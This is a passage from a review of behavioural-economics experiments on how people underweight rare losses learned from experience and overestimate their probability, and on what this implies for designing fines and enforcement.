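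| All 40 cards, known to be complete, with a record | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All 40 cards, not known to be complete, with a record | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| All 40 cards, known to be complete, no record | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 18 cards, none of them the rare one | under 0.01 | 0.04 |

In every group that saw the full deck, the median weight on a 5% chance of nothing was well above 0.05. Among people whose 18 cards did not include the rare card, the median weight was almost zero, although they knew that getting nothing was possible. The same could happen to a driver who knows that fines exist but has never received one.

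The other differences in the table are less certain. Removing the record seems to lower the weights, but the comparison with readers was clearly significant only for a 2.5% chance of winning. The high weights on getting nothing also reflect general caution, since these people gave even a 50% chance of nothing a weight of about two thirds.

### Repeated choice with a fair record

In the experiments with full decks and emptied boxes, people studied a gamble and then valued it. Someone who breaks a rule every day instead chooses repeatedly, and each choice has consequences.

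In their reanalysis of the 2003 data, Barron and Ursino kept only the people who had met the rare event about as often as expected (within one standard deviation). For the fine-like gamble, this left 11 of the 24, who took the gamble in 67% of their choices, compared with 60% for the whole group. Seeing the rare heavy loss about as often as expected therefore did not make people more careful about it. For two other gambles, the restricted group did respond more to the rare event. They chose a 10% chance of winning 32 in 43% of choices, compared with 27% for the whole group, and a 90% chance of losing 10 (otherwise nothing) in 47%, compared with 37%. In both cases, most choices were still against the gamble with the rare good outcome.

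Selecting people by what they saw is a weak method, because their own choices determined how much they saw. Barron and Ursino therefore ran a new experiment in which 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, which has the same average loss. After each choice, the students saw the payoffs of both options. Everyone saw the same sequence of outcomes, which contained exactly 15 losses. This removed sampling error over the full series and the hot stove effect, since people who stopped choosing the gamble still saw what it would have paid.

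The students gambled in 74% of their choices overall and in 80% of the last 50, even though they overestimated the chance of a loss when asked. Ten of the 15 losses came in the first 50 rounds, so always gambling in that half would have lost 200 points, compared with 150 for always taking the sure option. The students still gambled in 68% of those rounds. In the second half, always gambling would have lost only 100 points, which may explain part of the later rise in gambling.

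However, the experiment had only one gamble and 24 participants, and because the two options cost the same on average, a student who liked risk had no reason to avoid the gamble. But prospect theory predicts the opposite choice if it uses the weights that people show when they read the odds.

Other comparisons suggest that repetition matters. Barron and Ursino cite a study by Camilleri and Newell that compared sampling with repeated choice and found strong evidence of underweighting only in repeated choice. They also cite Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer, whose participants knew the payoffs and probabilities beforehand and still came to underweight rare events when they chose repeatedly with feedback. Hertwig and colleagues had concluded that experience alone was enough to cause underweighting, but their participants sampled so few outcomes that sampling error could produce the effect that repetition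 produces in longer experiments.

This suggests two different problems for fines. Someone deciding once whether to break a rule, based on a few past violations, mostly lacks information, so telling them the detection rate should help. Someone who breaks the rule every day may have seen a representative sample of outcomes, or may even know the odds, and still choose as if fines were rarer than they are, so information alone may do little to change their behavior.

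### Reversed gaps and extreme outcomes

Some researchers have found the opposite of the usual gap. Cubitt and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Glöckner and others in which people who sampled gambles seemed to overweight rare events more than people who read the odds. Aydogan and Gao mention the same study and one by Kellen and others, both with designs close to the original sampling experiments. They compare the finding with how people treat vague probabilities in general. When odds are imprecise, people distinguish less between probabilities, so they give small ones too much weight and large ones too little.

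A driver who has seen a few fines but doesn't know the exact rate might therefore react to a 1% chance much as to a 5% chance, and might be more cautious than either rate justifies. The driver probably needs to have seen or heard of at least one fine, since the group that drew 18 cards without the rare one gave it almost no weight. The same population can therefore show both reversed gaps and neglect, depending on who has encountered the event.

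The direction of the gap also depends on how researchers estimate it. Some compare the shares of choices that fit overweighting, and others fit a weighting curve while allowing for how much people value money. Results differ even among studies that fit curves, and Cubitt and colleagues list experiments in which the curve for experienced odds showed overweighting of rare events, underweighting, or neither.

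The size of an outcome can matter apart from its rarity. Ludvig and Spetch (2011) tested this in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* with gambles whose two outcomes were equally likely, so neither was rare. On some trials, people chose between coloured doors and saw the result at once. One door always lost 20 points, and another lost either 40 or nothing. Two more doors offered the same amounts as gains. On other trials, the same people read the odds and got no feedback.

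The 56 people in the analysis tended to gamble when they read about losses, but to take the sure loss when they had learned about the same losses from the doors. With gains, they avoided the gamble after reading and sought it after experience. The pattern held in a second experiment, in which 27 people first learned what the doors paid and then made all their test choices without feedback, so excitement over immediate wins and losses is unlikely to have caused the result.

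Recalling a few past outcomes does not explain this either. A random sample of outcomes from a 50% chance of losing 40 is as likely to look better than a sure loss of 20 as worse. Ludvig and Spetch proposed that people value experienced amounts differently from described ones. In later experiments with Christopher Madan, they offered another explanation, that people remember the best and worst outcomes of a session more easily than the others. In the door experiment, the worst outcome was the loss of 40.

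Most small samples don't include a rare heavy fine, but its size makes it easier to recall when it does occur. At a detection probability of 50%, a penalty that stands out as the worst outcome may deter people more after they have experienced it than after they have only read about it. At 10%, rarity seems to have the stronger effect, at least in simple gambles. People who learned from experience usually risked the loss of 32, even though it was by far the worst outcome in its problem. None of these experiments used a loss that was both as rare as 1% or 2% and large enough to hurt, so it is less clear how the two effects balance for serious penalties.

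### Choices soon after a rare loss

If recent outcomes count for more than old ones, a rare fine would matter most just after it happened and less as time passed. Hertwig and colleagues found some support for this. They split each person's draws into an earlier and a later half and predicted the final choice from the average payoffs in each half. Averages from the later half predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

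Other researchers have not consistently found this recency effect. Hau and colleagues reported no strong effect in their 2008 experiments, and Rakow, Demes and Newell found one only when people drew the samples themselves. Wulff and colleagues found recency in the pooled data only when people could decide when to stop drawing. They suggest that people stop when the latest draws settle the choice for them. Those draws would then agree with the choice even if they had no extra weight in memory.

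This matters less for someone who breaks a rule repeatedly, because there is no separate stage of free draws to end. In repeated choice, Ori Plonsky, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ido Erev described a different pattern in 2015, which they called the wavy recency effect. Soon after a rare loss, people may take the risk again, as if another loss were unlikely to follow so quickly. They then become more cautious for a number of choices before the effect wears off. Plonsky and his colleagues explained this as a search for patterns, in which people recall earlier moments that resembled the present one and choose what worked then.

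If fines had this wave effect, counting violations the day after a fine could make the fine look useless, while counting them a week or two later could make it look effective. But in a 2017 analysis of a wider set of experiments, Plonsky and Erev found the wave after rare losses only when people also saw the payoff of the option they didn't choose. Drivers who start paying after a fine usually don't learn whether they would have been caught that day, so their caution is more likely to follow the hot stove effect and last until they next risk not paying.

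## Probability judgements and choices about the same rare event

Most of the gambling experiments recorded only what people chose. When researchers ask people directly how likely a rare outcome is, the answers are usually too high. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, cite surveys in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when the true figure was 0.04%. Americans put a smoker's chance of lung cancer at 38% on average, when it is between 6% and 13%.

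People who overestimate the probability of a rare loss should avoid the risk, yet people who learn from experience tend to accept it. Those who overestimate the probability and those who accept the risk may not be the same people. Earlier experiments that collected both estimates and choices had not tested whether the same individuals overestimated the rare event and chose as if they underweighted it, so Barron and Yechiam asked each participant for both an estimate and a choice.

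### Estimates and choices from the same people

Barron and Yechiam's first experiment has the same design and choice figures as the one by Barron and Ursino in which 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20. The two reports should probably count as one piece of evidence. Barron and Yechiam add the students' probability estimates. From round 51 on, after every choice, each student typed in the percentage chance that the loss of 20 would come up in the next round.

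The students' estimates averaged 27%, while the share of losses they had seen so far averaged 16% over the same rounds. With a 27% chance of loss, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, compared with 3 for the sure option, but the students took the gamble in 80% of these rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the probability of a loss but chose as if they underweighted it, and none showed the opposite mismatch.

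This is hard to reconcile with Fox and Hadar's account, in which people weight the probability they have judged as prospect theory describes. Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve for losses gives a judged probability of 27% a weight of about 0.31. People should then find the gamble as bad as a sure loss of about 5 points, and most should refuse it.

Barron and Yechiam repeated the experiment with 40 students and 400 rounds, and paid each student for one round drawn at random. The sure option lost 1.3 points, and the gamble lost 3 points with a probability of 15% and 1 point otherwise. Half the students faced the same problem with 4 points added to every payoff, which turned all outcomes into gains but made no significant difference. In the second half of the rounds, the students estimated the probability of the rare outcome at 22% on average and took the gamble 81% of the time. Of the 25 who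 overestimated the probability, 20 still took the gamble more than half the time. Another 13 preferred the gamble but gave estimates below 15%, so their choices were consistent with their estimates.

Barron and Yechiam tested whether people overestimate how often a bad outcome occurs because losses are painful to remember. They offered 20 students a choice between a sure gain of 2.7 points and a 15% chance of 18 points. The rare outcome was now a prize, but the students still overestimated its probability, at 21% on average. At that probability the gamble is worth 3.8 points, yet they took it in only 23% of the rounds in which they gave estimates. All 20 overestimated the chance of winning the prize and chose as if they underweighted it.

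### Just after the rare event

In the first experiment, students took the gamble in 77% of rounds that followed a round without a loss and in 56% of rounds that followed a loss. Yet they estimated the chance of a loss at 28% after a round without one and 18% after a loss, so they were more careful when they thought a loss was less likely. Their estimates reflect a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance events correct themselves. In fact, losses in this sequence were slightly more common just after another loss. When the students looked back at the end, they put the chance of a loss at 8% after a loss and 26% otherwise.

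The experiment with 400 rounds showed the same shifts, but they were only 4 or 5 points each. They were also clearer in the average than in individual students. Eleven of the 40 students showed both shifts and five showed the reverse of both, a difference that could be due to chance. These shifts can't be the main reason why estimates and choices disagree, because even right after a loss, students in the second half of the first experiment overestimated the risk (18%) and still took the gamble in 74% of rounds.

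Barron and Yechiam then looked for the pattern outside the laboratory, in Israel, where suicide bombers struck on 71 of 700 days between September 2000 and August 2002. In the summer of 2002, 43 students rated from 1 to 5 how cautious they were about another attack on the day after a fatal bombing and on the day after a quiet day. Another 42 rated the chance of another attack. Caution was higher after a fatal attack (3.56 against 2.58), while the perceived chance was lower (2.21 against 3.52). Attacks were almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, although this difference was only marginally significant.

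The students recalled how they had felt, and nobody observed their behaviour. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so the study cannot show that any individual was both more cautious and less worried. If fines work the same way, a driver fined on Monday might think another fine that week unlikely and still drive more slowly. A survey taken that week would record a fall in perceived risk while the fine was having its strongest effect.

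### True odds on the screen, and pay for accuracy

Ben Newell's group at the University of New South Wales had students choose 120 times between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20. In the first experiment of *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* (Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2017), 40 students learned only from outcomes, while another 40 also had the exact odds on the screen throughout. The loss of 20 came up exactly 18 times in every sequence, so the stated 15% matched what they saw.

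The students who could see the odds still estimated the chance of a loss in the next round at 28%, against 30% for the others, and took the gamble about as often (71% against 70%). Only the students without the odds became more cautious right after a loss, when their rate of gambling fell from 72% to 60%.

In the second experiment, Liang and colleagues varied how 132 students earned money. One group earned money only from its choices. Another earned money from both its choices and the accuracy of its estimates, although being off by 10 points in all 80 rounds cost only 20 Australian cents. A third group made no choices but watched the outcomes of both options and earned money only for accurate estimates.

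| Experiment | Condition | Average estimate (true rate 15%) | Share taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barron and Yechiam | rare loss of 20 | 27% | 80% |
| Barron and Yechiam | rare worse outcome, 400 rounds | 22% | 81% |
| Barron and Yechiam | rare prize | 21% | 23% |
| Liang and colleagues | outcomes only | 30% | 70% |
| Liang and colleagues | outcomes and true odds | 28% | 71% |
| Liang and colleagues | pay for choices | 33% | 72% |
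| Liang and colleagues | pay for choices and estimates | 26% | 76% |
| Liang and colleagues | pay for estimates, no choices | 16% | none made |

(For Barron and Yechiam, the shares cover only the rounds with estimates, and for Liang and colleagues all rounds.)

Paying for accuracy therefore brought people's estimates closer to the truth without making them more careful. If anything, they gambled more. The increase in the second experiment could be chance, but Szollosi and colleagues analysed the same data, ran a new experiment with 240 people, and found a significant increase in the new one. Unlike the other groups, the group that only watched had nothing at stake in the outcomes and had a stronger incentive to be accurate, so the experiment does not show which of these made its estimates nearly correct.

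### Why estimates are high and choices look low

Random error alone can make estimates of rare events too high. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who believes the chance is 15% has much more room to err upwards than downwards. If they type 15 in two rounds out of three and, because they have no idea what comes next, 50 in the third, their average estimate is 27%. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu built a model on this principle in 1994, and Barron and Yechiam use it to explain the estimates in their study.

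The data fit this explanation fairly well. Error should raise estimates of rare prizes as much as estimates of rare losses, and it did. People who try harder should make fewer errors, and estimates improved when people were paid for accuracy. Liang and colleagues noticed that people's average estimates bunched around 0% and 50%, which suggests that some people used the middle of the scale to express uncertainty.

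Barron and Yechiam also suggest that rare events are easier to remember and so seem more frequent, but the evidence for this is weaker. At the end of their later experiments, Szollosi and colleagues asked people how many losses they had seen. The three groups' average answers were between 14.6 and 15.5, and the true number was 18. People who overestimated the chance of a loss on the next round had, if anything, slightly undercounted past losses.

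Barron and Yechiam explain the choices by reliance on small samples. The version of the recall rule that assumes five outcomes fits poorly, because a sample of five favours the gamble only if it contains no loss. The probability of that is 0.85^5, or 44%, far below the observed 80%. The rule predicts 85% if people recall one outcome and 72% if they recall two. For the rare prize, where the gamble looks better only if the sample contains the prize, it predicts 15% and 28%. The observed shares lie between these predictions, so samples of one or two outcomes would explain the results of all three experiments.

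But the predictions do not change smoothly with sample size. With seven recalled outcomes, a single loss of 20 averages less than 3 points per round, so the rule again predicts 72%. A researcher free to choose the sample size can therefore fit many results. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) provides a stricter test by comparing models that sample past outcomes at random with models that average all outcomes and give recent ones more weight. The random-sampling models predicted both the overall choice rates and individual decisions better.

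Szollosi and colleagues think there is no conflict between belief and choice to explain. In their view, most people assume that losses follow a pattern and try to predict the next one. They gamble when they expect no loss and choose the safe option when they expect one. Since losses are rare, they expect none in most rounds and so gamble in most of them.

Suppose someone estimates the chance of a loss at 10% in 80 rounds out of 100 and at 95% in the other 20, and gambles whenever the estimate is below the break-even rate of 15%. Their average estimate is 27%, yet they gamble in 80% of rounds. Both figures match the averages from Barron and Yechiam's first experiment, and every choice in the example follows from the person's estimate in that round.

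Szollosi and colleagues found that 77% of their participants gave estimates of the chance of a loss that changed systematically with the number of rounds since the last one. In rounds where they gave a higher estimate, 83% were less likely to gamble. Paying participants for accurate estimates also changed their choices, which suggests that beliefs influence choices.

The correlations show that choices vary with estimates in the expected direction, but not that people gamble only when they think it is worthwhile. Barron and Yechiam also found that, among their 40 students, those with higher estimates gambled less (r = −0.48), yet they concluded that the students gambled more than their estimates justified. Szollosi and colleagues call choices only roughly consistent with estimates. Their explanation also applies less well to the 23% whose estimates showed no pattern. About half of those people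 underestimated the loss, which by itself would justify gambling.

Plonsky and his colleagues proposed that people choose what worked at similar moments in the past. If so, looking for patterns and relying on small samples may also be the same process. In Erev's example, a gamble has a 10% chance of a loss, and someone in round 64 looks for earlier rounds that followed the same three outcomes. About 44 rounds match if none of those three outcomes was a loss, but fewer than five match if one was. Someone looking for a pattern therefore has only a small sample to rely on after a recent loss.

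The question may also affect the answer. Erev and Plonsky (2023), in *The J/DM Separation Paradox and the Reliance on the Small Samples Hypothesis*, argue that people give a rare event more weight simply because describing it or asking for its probability requires naming it. They add that feedback weakens this effect, which fits the finding that naming the loss of 20 in every round did not stop people from gambling. But the group that only watched outcomes answered the same question in every round and was nearly correct, so naming the event does not always lead people to overestimate its probability.

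These explanations have different implications for enforcement. If people hold stable beliefs and disregard them, correcting the beliefs would accomplish little. If they are trying to predict each round, telling them that detection is random could help by removing the reason to look for safe moments. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, however, showing the exact odds on the screen changed neither estimates nor the overall rate of gambling.

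### Announcing the odds before feedback begins

When an authority publishes its detection rate, people first get a description of the risk and then gain experience of it. Studies in which people are only told the odds suggest that publishing the rate should make rare, severe fines effective. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, 80% of people preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Erev points out that this preference appears to favour heavily fining one violation in a thousand over charging everyone a small amount.

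In *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), Erev, Ert and colleagues tested how feedback affects choices when people can also see the odds. They gave 125 students 30 problems with 25 choices each and kept the odds on the screen throughout. The students received no feedback in the first five rounds, but after each later choice they saw what both options paid. At the end, each student received the payoff of one randomly chosen round in shekels, so a loss of 20 would have cost them about $5.

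In the problem closest to a rare fine, participants chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. They chose the gamble 49% of the time before feedback, 65% after five rounds of feedback, and 64% in the last five of the 20 feedback rounds. The shift towards the gamble therefore came early and did not grow within those 20 rounds.

The students were almost evenly split at the start, so the experiment shows people moving from indifference to risk taking, not abandoning a clear preference for safety. Erev and colleagues suggest that the students had no strong initial aversion to the rare loss because a 1-in-20 event is not as rare as the 1-in-1,000 events in the classic demonstrations. One of their experiments ruled out the possibility that people give rare events less weight simply because they expect to choose repeatedly.

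The move is still hard to justify as learning, because these students had the exact odds in front of them and knew as much about the gamble in round 5 as in round 25. Most people would see no loss of 20 in five rounds, and someone who did not know the odds could reasonably lower their estimate of the chance of that loss after such a run.

The stated odds did matter when the gamble was clearly worse. In another problem, the students chose between 19 points for sure and a gamble that paid 20 points nine times in ten but otherwise lost 20. Relative to the sure payment, the gamble is like a violation that earns 1 point, with a 10% chance of detection and a fine of 40, so the expected fine is 4 points. The recall rule with five outcomes predicts that people will break the rule 59% of the time, but the students mostly chose the sure payment, and feedback did not reverse this.

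Erev and colleagues built both results into a model called BEAST (Best Estimate And Sampling Tools). It assumes that people respond to the average payoff, which they can work out from the description, and to a few mental samples of outcomes. It also assumes that people try to avoid immediate regret, especially when they get feedback. A person who takes the sure loss of 1 sees 19 times in 20 that the gamble would have lost nothing. The researchers invited others to outperform the model on new problems. Of the 25 entries, the 12 best were all variants of BEAST.

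Other work that Liang and colleagues review is divided on how much descriptions matter once people have experience. Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer found that descriptions influenced repeated choices, while Lejarraga and Gonzalez found that people neglected them. In a 2016 study, Weiss-Cohen and others found that people relied mainly on experience but took account of descriptions that contained new information. A 2015 study by Yechiam, Rakow and Newell found more underweighting when people received summaries of the outcomes. Accurately announcing that 95% of violations went unpunished could likewise increase underweighting of the risk of being caught.

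An announcement therefore probably works best on people who have little or no experience of breaking the rule, or when the expected fine is much larger than the gain from breaking it. If the expected fine is only slightly larger than the gain, a few unpunished violations can be enough to cancel the announcement's effect.

### What surveys of perceived risk can show

If a survey about the running example found that people put the 5% chance of being caught at 10% on average, well above the break-even rate of 3.3%, this would not show that the policy deters them. The students who made choices in these experiments also overestimated the chance of the rare loss, putting it on average at about 1.5 to 2.2 times its true rate, and they still took the gamble most of the time. A survey average can also be high because a minority answer "50%" when they don't know, which the distribution of answers would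 reveal.

Outside the laboratory, even if people judged the chance of detection accurately, their choices would not show whether they underweight it, because the researcher rarely knows what a violation is worth to them. The smokers in the lung cancer survey overestimated their risk but saw no inconsistency in smoking, since they thought the pleasure was worth it. A speeding driver could likewise think that arriving on time is worth the risk of being caught.

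Compliance also doesn't show what people believe about their risk of being caught. The students who were offered a rare prize overrated their chance of winning it and still mostly chose the sure payment. Under frequent light enforcement, the rare event is getting away with a violation. If the authority catches 85% of violations, people might overrate their chance of escape, put the rate at 79%, and still comply. Violations could then be rare even though people believe enforcement is weaker than it is. Someone who complies after a recent fine may even think another is unlikely.

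Surveys can still be useful for comparing people, since those who give higher estimates tend to take less risk. But the wording of the question seems to affect how much risk people report. In the experiments, people's average estimates of the chance of a loss in the next round were up to 2.2 times the true rate, but they were close to correct when asked how many losses they had seen. A survey of drivers could ask how often they have parked without paying and how many fines they received, then compare the answers with their estimates of the risk of being fined and with what they do next.

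## Experiments in which rule breaking is fined

In the laboratory gambles, people lost points by chance, and taking the gamble broke no rule. Enforcement experiments add a temptation to do something wrong, an inspector and a fine. *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) used such experiments to compare frequent light enforcement with rare heavy enforcement. Its four studies had 816 participants, some of them students and others recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

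### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

The American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), a news article, describes a two-stage experiment in which participants had many opportunities to earn more money by reporting a false result. In the first stage, nobody checked the reports, so the researchers could see how often each person cheated when there was no risk of a fine. Before the second, participants learned that the researchers would check a random sample of reports and fine them for every false one they found. One group then faced frequent checks and small fines, and the other faced rare checks and large fines. The expected fine was the same under both policies, so a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would have cheated equally often under either.

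Frequent small fines reduced cheating more in all the studies. The advantage was larger when inspections were rarer and disappeared at moderate inspection probabilities.

The rule that people recall five past outcomes predicts this pattern. In the running example, raising detection from 1% to 10% and cutting the fine to match lowers the predicted share of violations from 95% to 59%. Raising detection from 25% to 50% lowers it only from 24% to 19%, because most samples of five already contain a fine when the authority detects a quarter of violations. The American Technion Society reports that where enforcement reaches fewer than 10% of violations, an increase of a few percentage points is enough to reduce violations drastically. The recall rule also predicts this, since raising detection from 5% to 8% lowers predicted violations by about 11 points, while raising it from 50% to 53% lowers them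 by less than 4.

However, a taste for risk would produce much the same results. Someone who likes risk prefers more variable fines, and so cheats more when fines are rare and heavy. In the running example, the standard deviation of the fine for one violation is about 15 points at a detection probability of 1%, 4.5 at 10%, 2.6 at 25% and 1.5 at 50%. A risk lover would therefore also see a big difference between two policies with rare detection and a small one between two with moderate detection. Becker had already inferred from crime statistics that offenders like risk.

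The two explanations predict different timing. Under a policy of rare, heavy fines, a person who likes risk would cheat more from the start, while a person who relies on small samples would be careful until they had some unpunished violations to recall. Teodorescu's group favours the second explanation, and according to the news article, the initial deterrent effect of a heavy fine soon wears off. Evidence from the laboratory gambles also supports the second explanation. Most people who read the odds refused to risk the rare loss of 32 points, whereas people with a general taste for risk would have accepted it.

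Frequent fines had a greater advantage among people who had cheated more in the first stage, partly because someone who never cheats cannot cheat less. Experience probably matters too. Someone who cheats often runs into frequent fines within a few rounds, while someone who cheats occasionally may never find out which policy is in force.

The expected fine for a violation is the same under these policies, but checking 10% of reports takes ten times as many inspections as checking 1%. The studies show that extra inspections reduce cheating more than larger fines do, but not whether the reduction is worth the cost of the inspections. Becker's case for rare inspections and large fines rested on that cost as well as on deterrence.

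### A known fine with unknown odds

Authorities usually publish the fine for an offence but seldom publish how often they catch offenders. Teodorescu's group copied this by telling participants the size of the fine beforehand but not the inspection rate. Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, even though the announcement should have helped the large fines by letting people fear them before ever paying one.

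One reason may be that people infer little about the chance of paying a fine from its size. In *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), 675 people played a one-off game in groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points (about €9) that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. If an enforcer detected the theft, the charity got its money back and the thief paid a fine of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. Another player chose the detection probability, from 25% to 85%, and higher settings cost more. The potential thief knew the fine but not the detection probability, and guessed that probability for each of the four fines. A correct guess could earn 2,000 points.

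On average, potential thieves expected about the same detection probability whatever the fine. They could have taken a high fine as a sign that the enforcers cared about the offence and watched closely, or that they were using the fine as a substitute for watching. When a player had deliberately chosen the fine, enforcers set higher detection probabilities for higher fines, so the potential thieves missed a real signal. Detection was unrelated to the fine only when a computer had drawn the fine at random.

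A larger fine can deter theft even if it doesn't change people's beliefs about the chance of detection. Taking the money is profitable on average if the detection probability is below 1,500/(1,500 + s), where s is the fine. This threshold is 94% for a fine of 100 points and 44% for a fine of 1,900. A thief who expects a 55% chance of detection in both cases would gain 620 points on average under the smaller fine and lose 370 under the larger. But a legislature that raises a fine probably won't make people feel more closely watched. The experiment is less informative about rare detection, because the lowest probability enforcers could choose was 25% and nobody could learn from earlier rounds.

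*Breaking bad* (Hakimov and Kajackaite, 2022) studies learning in a large online experiment with a repeated cheating game in which the researchers could observe each lie. Few participants cheated when the researchers asked them to report honestly and promised not to check, and few cheated when the researchers did check. In the main version, participants did not know whether there were checks. Those who went some rounds without a check began to cheat significantly more often and ended with the highest cheating rates.

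Some of the increase in cheating after unchecked rounds is sensible learning. Suppose an inspector, if there is one, checks one report in five at random, and a person starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an inspector exists. After ten unchecked rounds, the person should lower that estimate to 0.8^10/(1 + 0.8^10), or about 10%. Cheating more at that point is not evidence that the person underweights detection.

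Learning about the risk cannot be the whole explanation. People whom the researchers had promised not to check knew that the detection probability was zero, so underweighting could not have lowered it further, yet they cheated little. Something other than perceived risk must explain why they behaved differently from people who found out by getting away with cheating. Hakimov and Kajackaite describe the second case as a malfunctioning institution that erodes good behaviour. Perhaps people feel trusted when they are promised no checks, but take an inspector's failure to appear as permission to cheat. Long runs of unpunished violations could therefore weaken compliance in a way that a recall model leaves out.

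### Severity when people know the odds

By contrast, Friesen found in the laboratory experiments of *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* that raising the severity of punishment deterred people more than an equivalent increase in its probability. She notes that this differs from empirical research on crime. Teodorescu's group attributes such findings to designs in which people read about a policy and decide once, whereas real offenders learn about enforcement through repeated experience.

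This explanation is plausible, but Friesen's result doesn't require it. Ordinary risk aversion is enough. In Becker's formula for the expected utility of an offence, a 1% increase in the detection probability p lowers expected utility by 1% of

p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]

and a 1% increase in the fine f lowers it by about 1% of

p × f × U′(Y − f)

where U′ is the extra worth of one more point. For a risk-neutral person both expressions equal the expected fine. For a risk-averse person, each further point of fine hurts more than the one before, so the second expression is larger. Take someone whose utility is the square root of their wealth, who would have 100 points after an undetected offence and faces a fine of 50. A given percentage increase in the fine then deters them about a fifth more than the same increase in the probability, even though they weigh every probability correctly.

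Prospect theory also predicts that, when people read the odds, doubling the fine deters them more than doubling the chance of detection. On Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve, doubling a 5% chance of a loss increases its weight by only about half, while doubling the fine nearly doubles how bad the loss feels. The recall rule makes the opposite prediction, because under it the size of a rare fine hardly matters. The table applies prospect theory and the recall rule to the running example, starting from a detection probability of 5% and a fine of 30 points.

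| Change in policy | Increase in the weighted value of the fine, if people read the odds | Share of choices that break the rule, if people recall five outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None (5%, 30 points) | – | 77% |
| Double the fine (5%, 60 points) | 84% | 77% |
| Double the detection probability (10%, 30 points) | 53% | 59% |

The description-experience gap could therefore reconcile the two sets of results. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* argues that research on one-off gambles with stated odds naturally suggests severe punishment, even if enforcement is then less frequent, while gentle and frequent punishment tends to work better in practice. The gambles of Hertwig and colleagues fit this argument well, since people who read the odds were put off more by the rare heavy loss, and people who sampled the outcomes were put off more by the frequent light one.

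But comparing separate experiments cannot establish that how people learned the odds affected the results, because any other difference between the experiments could also explain them. A better test would give everyone the same opportunity to cheat under the same two policies, but have half of them read the odds and the other half learn them from fines.

*Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (Henderson, 2024) covers the half of such a test in which people are told the odds. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the result of a virtual coin flip and reported it. Those who saw the lower-paying result could gain about 50 cents by lying. Each person made a single report and knew the audit probability, which was 0, 1% or 10%. Some groups faced a $1 fine if an audit caught them lying, some were offered a reward if it found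 them honest, and some had both incentives. The table covers the people who saw the lower-paying result.

| Audit probability | Consequence of an audit | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 24% |
| 1% | $1 fine for lying | 15% |
| 10% | $1 fine for lying | 10% |
| 1% | $1 reward for honesty | 27% |
| 10% | $1 reward for honesty | 34% |
| 1% | $10 reward for honesty | 16% |
| 1% | $10 reward for honesty or $1 fine for lying | 7% |

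A 1% chance of a $1 fine lowers the average payoff from lying by one cent, yet cheating fell by more than a third, a marginally significant drop (p = 0.10). People who overweight a rare penalty they have read about would be expected to react this way, and the participants had no chance to learn from experience how rarely the fine is imposed.

Overweighting doesn't explain well why a 1% chance of a fine deterred lying. Even someone who treated the 1% chance as 10% would expect 90 cents from lying and 50 cents from honesty. The people who changed their minds must either have already found lying nearly too unpleasant to be worth the money, or have reacted more to the existence of an audit than to its odds. Henderson points out that people should also have overweighted a 1% chance of a $1 reward, which had no such effect. He considers whether fear of punishment makes people avoid the outcome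 without much regard to its probability. That would fit the small difference in lying between a 1% and a 10% chance of a fine, though this difference could be random. Because the fine was always $1, the experiment cannot compare the effect of a fine's size with that of its probability.

### Punishing the first violations

Punishing every violation takes a lot of enforcement if many people break the rule, but little if it quickly persuades them to stop. Erev and colleagues tested this with 80 students in groups of four, using the same payoffs as in their simulation of early punishment. In each of 200 rounds, every student pressed one of two unmarked buttons. The left button always gave 1 point, and the right button gave 3 points, or none if the computer punished the choice. The students weren't told about a rule or the payoffs, and they saw only their own result and running total.

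The computer punished either one violator in each round (the uniform policy) or the first 200 violations in each group (the early policy). Students pressed the right button in 67% of choices under the uniform policy and 8% under the early one. The simulation had predicted 79% and 10%.

The early policy also used far fewer punishments than the uniform policy. Groups under the early policy broke the rule only 56 times on average, so the computer punished every violation and had most of its 200 punishments left. Under the uniform policy, the computer used more than 190 in every group.

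As in the simulation, the high violation rate under the uniform policy doesn't show that anyone neglected the risk. Each group broke the rule 536 times on average and received between 190 and 200 punishments, so about 36% of violations were punished. The expected fine per violation was therefore about 1.1 points, against a gain of 2, and students who kept pressing the right button had correctly learned that it earned almost twice as much as the left.

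If all four people break the rule under the uniform policy, each gains 2 points and has a one-in-four chance of being fined, so the fine would have to be at least 8 points to make violations unprofitable. Under the early policy, a fine slightly above 2 points would be enough. The experiment is evidence for concentrating punishments where people first learn about a rule. It provides little evidence about rare detection, because the computer detected every press of the button.

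*Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement* (Perry, Erev and Haruvy, 2002) proposes a "bad lottery" as a cheaper way to make punishment frequent and immediate. The authority signals to offenders at once that it has spotted the violation, but the penalty comes later and only with some probability. Erev and colleagues cite the same article for the finding that people underweight improbable punishments more as the probability falls, so an authority that fines very few violations has the most to gain from such a substitute.

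How well the lottery deters violations depends on how unpleasant the notices are. Suppose the authority in the running example spots half of all violations, sends each offender a notice straight away, and later fines one notice in ten at 30 points. The overall chance of a fine is still 5% and the expected fine is still 1.5 points. If the notices don't bother people, the recall rule still predicts violations in 77% of choices. If a notice feels as bad as losing 3 points, the prediction falls to about 17%, because most samples of five now contain at least two notices or a fine.

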